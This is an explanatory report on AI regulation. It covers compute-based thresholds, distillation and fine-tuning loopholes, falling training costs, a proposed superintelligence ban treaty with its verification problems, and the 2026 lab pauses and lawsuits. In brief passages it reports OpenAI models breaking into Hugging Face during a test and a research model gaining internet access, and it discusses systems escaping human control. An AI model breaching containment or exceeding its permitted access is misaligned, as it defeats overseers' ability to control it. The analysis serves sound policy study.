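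President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 also set thresholds, telling companies to report to the American federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because a small biological design tool can be dangerous in ways that a small chatbot isn't. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

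### A first filter

In the main defence of these thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that compute was the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and developers can estimate compute before training and outsiders can check it. But Heim and Koessler thought compute too imperfect a measure to determine what a developer must do about a risk. In their scheme, regulators use the threshold to identify models that need attention, and what happens next depends on tests of those models.

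A high threshold also exempts most developers. Even Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, which both build general-purpose models, fall below California's threshold by the estimates Schwab and colleagues used. This makes training compute something of a chokepoint.

People are also less likely to disagree about a count of operations than about how dangerous a model is. The three chemistry experts who assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 couldn't agree on how much it would help an attacker. Engineers working from the same training records should arrive at similar totals, though they might disagree about whether to count failed runs or the operations a larger model used to generate training text for a smaller one.

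Checking how much training compute a developer has used is harder when the developer wants to hide it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways for states to verify each other's large training runs, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technical methods, while whistleblower programmes could start sooner. Baker and colleagues also point out that even perfect proof that a developer stayed under a limit doesn't show that the limit makes anyone safer.

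The basic weakness of any compute threshold is that harm depends on what a model can do, who uses it and what safeguards it has, and compute is only a rough guide to the first. The nudifier sites run on models far smaller than the ones these laws cover. A much larger model that stays on a company's servers, with good filters and vetted users, may hurt nobody.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher then at Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection is stronger against a fixed number than against measuring compute at all, because a regulator could in principle update the number as the relationship changes.

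### Cheaper training

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations after about 14 months. At the high end, it would take under four months. To keep covering models of the same ability, the EU would have to cut its threshold by at least two-thirds every year.

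The range is so wide partly because nobody can observe this kind of progress directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it by fitting this equation to benchmark results:

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability score and *F* is its training compute. The researchers first used families of models that share a training recipe to estimate *k*, which describes how much the score rises with extra compute. They then looked at how *b* rises over time. If *b* rises by *k* × log 3 in a year, developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same score. The main estimate leaves out models trained on the outputs of larger ones, so it may understate what a developer can achieve below a compute threshold.

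Patel and Han (2026) got a lower figure from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. But their largest runs used a millionth of the compute set as the EU's threshold, and companies' private methods may have improved faster. The large contribution from data matters for the law because a count of operations doesn't measure the quality of the training text.

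A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models over time, because cheaper chips let more developers afford 10²⁵ operations. Meanwhile, it misses more small models with abilities that used to require much larger ones.

### Distillation and modification

A developer can also benefit from compute that somebody else used. In distillation, it trains a small model on a large model's outputs, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. If the large model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one takes 5 × 10²⁴, the small one is under every threshold in the table. The preamble to the AI Act counts compute used to generate training data, which would include the compute used to run the large model to produce the examples, but not clearly the compute used to train it.

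New York's original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Legislators also dropped that clause in the amendments, so the law now covers a distilled model only if its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

Modifying a finished model takes even less compute. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For the model in the example, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Removing its safeguards, or undoing a data filter as in the protein experiments, would take a tiny fraction of that.

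The one-third rule has the good purpose of sparing the thousands of businesses that adapt a model to their own documents. But once a model's weights are public, the number of operations is a poor measure of danger. A hospital may use far more compute to teach a model its filing system than a criminal uses to remove the model's refusals.

### More computation at the time of use

Training thresholds also do not count inference, the computation a model does each time someone uses it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model in the example uses roughly 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If a user lets it write a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand, the answer takes about a thousand times as much computation and may be far better, but the model's training count stays at 3.6 × 10²⁵. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold depends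 on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. Even the most technically detailed defence of the EU's threshold leaves enforcement at the inference stage as an open problem.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, links a speed-up in capabilities to several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning and more inference, and models began to write out their reasoning before answering. Progress sped up on three of the four measures that Epoch examined. The fourth came from a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, so extra computation may have had less chance to help.

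Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator that could track only total computing capacity would underestimate how much work AI agents can do.

### What the figures for 2026 measure

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure describes the cost of using models, not training them, so it doesn't justify dividing the EU's threshold by 13. Prices can fall because chips improve or sellers compete, even if training is no cheaper. The rate of decline also varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

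Once a model has a dangerous ability, more people can afford to use it as the price of running it falls. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the most advanced models on several benchmarks. With that lag, a threshold that catches the first model with a new ability would give a government a year or less before people can run something similar at home.

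A second figure comes from OpenAI, which in November published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

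Loss falls when a developer uses better methods or more compute, so this doesn't mean that training has become seven times as efficient. The blogger gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed scale-up and two years of research at once. A compute threshold would register only the part of the drop that came from a larger run. The data also come from one company, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the test sample was small.

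A regulator might measure a model's loss instead of its training compute, since loss would take account of better data and methods, which a count of operations ignores. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post in which OpenAI's chief scientist released the data, proposes perplexity, a version of loss, as a common measure for safety standards. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

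But loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Mowshowitz adds that loss depends on how each company divides text into tokens and on its training data, so a regulator would struggle to compare companies. A count of operations is at least comparable across companies, and in California and New York it includes reinforcement learning.

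### Which uses survive the drift

Developments since 2024 support much of Hooker's criticism. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. But legislators have mostly used thresholds as Heim and Koessler recommended, to choose which models to examine. Errors in a threshold matter less for that purpose than they would for a ban.

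In the example of the hundred developers, suppose the regulator lowers the threshold to catch small but dangerous models, and also catches some careful developers. If everything above the threshold is banned, each careful developer caught is a loss of $8 million. If the threshold only triggers the licensing test from the earlier section, the loss is $1.8 million, which is $1 million for the test plus a 1 in 10 chance of losing the $8 million through a wrong refusal. Catching a reckless developer is worth $280 million under the ban and about $251 million under the test. For each additional reckless developer it catches, the lower threshold is therefore worthwhile if it catches fewer than 35 additional careful ones under the ban, or up to 139 under the test.

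Reporting costs a careful developer less than testing, so the regulator could set the reporting threshold even lower. Reporting alone doesn't stop anyone, but the regulator can use the reports to decide which companies to visit.

Even a low threshold doesn't cover a dangerous model that falls below it, and that model does the same damage whether the rule above the threshold is a ban or a test. A threshold therefore shouldn't work as a safe harbour, meaning a promise that developers below it have no duties. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the state legislature's finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The EU's power to designate a model below the threshold is a better answer, because the Commission can use it as soon as tests reveal a danger.

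Drift damages a ban on training above a fixed number of operations more than it damages other uses of a compute limit. The ban would keep stopping large runs, including harmless ones, while developers found ways to reach the same abilities below the limit. Proposals to cap training worldwide therefore need a way to lower the cap, and somebody with the authority to do it quickly. Even lowering the cap would eventually fail. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

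Even for reporting and testing, governments will have to revise their thresholds. Under the AI Act, the Commission is expected to do this as training becomes more efficient. In 2028, a year after New York's law takes effect, the state's regulator will publish its first recommendations for updating it. By then, even on the slowest estimate in *The Closing Window*, the compute needed for a given ability will have fallen by two thirds. The legislature will still have to vote on any change.

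## Is there a case for banning the most capable systems?

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to ban building the most capable AI systems, at least for some years, rather than only examine them. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every kind of mental work. Nobody can show that such a system would do more harm than good on average, so the case for a ban rests largely on the possibility that a mistake would be permanent.

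### The value of waiting

Suppose that a new AI system would bring benefits of $100 billion a year, and that there is a 20% chance it would also do $400 billion of harm a year. The expected harm is $80 billion a year, so on average the system is worth $20 billion a year. A government that had to decide permanently today should allow it. But the government may be able to wait a year while researchers find out whether the system is harmful. The table shows what each choice is worth over two years.

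| Situation | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw the system, and a year of research reveals whether it is harmful | +$40 billion | +$80 billion |
| The government can withdraw the system, and a year of research reveals whether it is harmful | +$100 billion | +$80 billion |
| Nobody can withdraw the system, and research reveals nothing | +$40 billion | +$20 billion |

Waiting a year is better only if the government can't withdraw the system after release and research during that year can show whether it is harmful. The government gives up the first year's benefits, but it can then refuse a harmful system, and it has an 80% chance of gaining $100 billion from a safe one. If it can withdraw the system later, it should allow the release now and use the research to decide whether to stop. If the research reveals nothing, waiting loses a year's benefits without improving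 the decision.

A temporary ban can make sense even when the expected benefits of release are positive, but only if the release is hard to reverse and someone learns something during the delay. A developer that collects the benefits and bears little of the harm won't choose to wait, so the state would have to require the delay.

A related idea in international law is the precautionary principle, under which states shouldn't postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when delay could have irreversible results. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this principle and the right to life already oblige states to act on the risk of human extinction from AI. That would be a duty to regulate, which a state could meet without a ban.

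### How fast should an economy adopt AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may bring a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. In a simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology when:

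*N* − *O* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × [*O* / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1) × *N* / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

*N* is the sector's yearly output with the new technology and *O* is its yearly output with the old one, so the left side is what the sector gains now by switching. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. *μ* is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is how quickly a disaster would arrive if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket adds the old output the sector would permanently lose to the lasting damage, and *δ* is that damage as a multiple of the new output. *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

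Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will happen. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster, arriving after 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the estimate falls to about 8%. They also assume that half the sectors would get stuck with the new technology and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, their rule implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years and that full adoption takes about 40 years.

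If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, the first sectors should switch after about nine years, but the last should wait almost 60. A better technology should take longer to spread because the damage grows along with its abilities, and because an economy with fast growth ahead of it loses little by starting late.

The model supports temporary bans in particular sectors more than a ban on the technology everywhere. A single tax delays adoption in every sector but can't change which sectors adopt the technology first, and the most harmful uses may be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman's examples include disinformation on social media. A government can instead ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until it has a safe record elsewhere. The model's exact dates deserve little weight because nobody knows the true parameter values.

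Their most debatable assumption is that society learns about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that society learns only by using the technology, and that wider use reveals more. If the system in the two-year example is irreversible, the best choice in his model is to release it to about two thirds of its users at first, which is worth $47 billion. Even if the chance of harm were 26%, so that a year of full use lost $4 billion on average, releasing it to just under half the users would be worthwhile because of what that revealed.

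Gans's assumption suits harms that depend on how millions of people react, such as misinformation or disruption to schools. It is much less suited to a system that could escape human control. In his model, harm grows in proportion to use, so a small release is a low-risk experiment, but a single copy of an uncontrollable system might do all the damage. Research can also be irreversible even if nobody deploys the result. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumes this on the grounds that people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. If the same is true of superintelligence, a government has to act before anyone builds it.

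### Why damages can't stop a race

After an extinction there would be nobody to sue and nobody to pay. Developers might still hold back because they would die too, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fear need not slow a race. In the simplest version of the model, two rivals compete and the first to deploy takes everything. Their expected payoffs are:

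First: *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

Second: −(1 − *π*) × *D*

*V* is the prize, *I* is the cost of deploying, *π* is the chance that the system is safe, and *D* is what each rival loses in a catastrophe. A rival loses the same amount in a catastrophe whether it goes first or second, so *D* drops out when it compares the two. Going first is better whenever *π* × *V* is larger than *I*, however large *D* is.

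Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being safe, deploying it costs $90 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each of two rivals $10 trillion. Each rival will race for any prize above $100 billion. But the prize would have to be about $1.2 trillion for the winner to break even after counting its own expected loss from a catastrophe, and about $2.3 trillion to justify the risk to both rivals.

This result depends heavily on the loser getting nothing. If the rivals had agreed to give the loser about 48% of the prize, neither would deploy too early in this example. Tan also assumes that the race is already under way. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, mutual restraint can be stable if the rivals choose before a race begins and fear the catastrophe more than they want the lead.

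Tan proposes that developers post capital before they deploy, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money, whether or not anything went wrong. In the model, the deposit has to be twice what the catastrophe would cost each rival, or $20 trillion, which Tan accepts is impossible. But the formula behind that figure assumes the developer loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe. If deploying without a certificate always forfeited the deposit, as Tan's description implies, $2 trillion would be enough. That is still an enormous sum, though a smaller deposit would deter some deployments.

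The scheme is a licence backed by a fine paid in advance. This ensures that the money can be collected, but someone still has to certify the system, and the doubts about safety tests apply here too. The scheme also takes effect only at deployment, and harm can happen before then, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A ban on training would take effect earlier.

### What the proposals would ban

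The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on strongly enforced international limits for AI by the end of 2026, now less than four weeks away. It left governments to choose the limits.

A public statement the following month was more specific about what to ban. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable. Tens of thousands of people had signed it by late 2025, but it included no method for an inspector to recognise a project heading for superintelligence.

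*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The United States and China would lead the agreement and recruit other countries. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would not need approval or monitoring.

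The treaty's upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could already download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid new training on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if better methods cut the computing needed by two thirds each year, a single chip could match that cluster's results after three years of such improvements.

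For that reason, the treaty would restrict research as well as chips. It would stop work on more capable general-purpose AI and work that could undermine the treaty's verification, but allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. They make an exception because they think superintelligence could kill everyone and nobody knows how to make it safe.

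The ban could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious project under global monitoring. They concede that governments lack the political will for the full treaty, and propose starting with transparency measures.

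Others want to slow development rather than stop it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its later post, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests that it may be good to start with American regulation instead of waiting for a treaty. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but they did not call for a slowdown now.

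### Could anyone check?

An inspector would have to confirm that a country's known data centres were doing only what it had declared, and that it had no hidden ones. For the first task, Baker and colleagues describe technical methods, including devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that compare a centre's power use with the work it reports. For now, a country determined to cheat could probably get round them. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies can help with both tasks, but their success depends on whether the people involved talk.

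Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but smaller runs could also break the draft treaty. At the same assumed speed, 1,000 chips could perform the 10²⁴ operations needed to do so in about a month. Inspectors would also have to find existing chips, including some that smugglers have hidden from the American government.

The research restrictions would be even harder to verify, because a new training method can fit in a notebook. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to interview and monitor. But a government might still struggle to distinguish an engineer making a legal model cheaper to run from one making the next model more capable.

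### The case against a ban

A long ban could lead to deaths that the banned systems would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths. Each year of delay would then mean 6 million more deaths. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 1,300. The calculation depends on how much that year reduces the risk, so even a 10% chance of extinction would not justify a delay that left it unchanged. No one has a reliable way to measure how much a delay would reduce the risk. Jackson and colleagues, whose work drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on how to model such risks.

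Rivals may also refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. The treaty's members would therefore put pressure on outsiders, first with export controls and sanctions and, if those failed, by disrupting their projects. A government that thought the danger exaggerated might treat such disruption as an attack.

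A ban would also give power to those who enforce it. The treaty would begin with a council of two governments and involve tracking both chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without a ban, a company could build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If superintelligence is far off, the surveillance would start decades before the danger it was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would limit abuse but could let one party block action against itself.

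The last objection concerns the limit a ban would set. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviewees were divided over whether governments or developers should set red lines, meaning limits that would trigger a strong response. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to red lines.

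Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them. A limit such as "no autonomous self-improvement" is hard to apply, since software already helps to improve other software. A limit based on a test score is easy to apply, but a developer can cross it harmlessly or do something dangerous without reaching it. The draft treaty has both problems. Its limit on operations is precise but only loosely related to danger, while its limit on research is more closely related to danger but vague.

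They also worried about timing. One researcher at a leading company thought that limits chosen early would look silly later. A researcher who had left such a company warned that limits set too late are "useless when you actually need them". Another former employee called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is the usual trade-off with a bright-line ban, which ignores useful facts but is harder to argue with.

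The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how widely they disagree. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they didn't choose at random, and held the interviews before the break-ins of 2026.

### The pauses and lawsuits of 2026

Developers have already tried pausing on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

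Anthropic went further on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. In reply, the AI Futures Project forecast that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The forecasters favour a much longer slowdown, but their low estimate is plausible when one company delays one stage of its work and its rivals carry on.

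A company's own pause therefore seems more useful for fixing a known fault than for gaining time. OpenAI's pause gave it a chance to improve its containment, which helps even if a competitor overtakes it. But no outsider can make a company pause again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

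Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the company really wants to slow down. The six-week delay is some evidence against his view, though a company that expected to lose only a few days would give up little by announcing it.

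Companies that coordinate with each other take a legal risk. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Whatever the court decides, the threat of such suits gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises to each other. A legal ban would largely avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

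On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

A court order could have force, since Clearview seems to have obeyed an American order after ignoring several European ones. But a judge would have to decide which models count as the most advanced and what evidence would justify lifting the halt, without a legislature's staff or a treaty's inspectors. The order would also bind only the companies in the case. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot could continue, and if the estimate of a six-month lag is still about right, one of them could catch up before American courts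 finished hearing the appeals.
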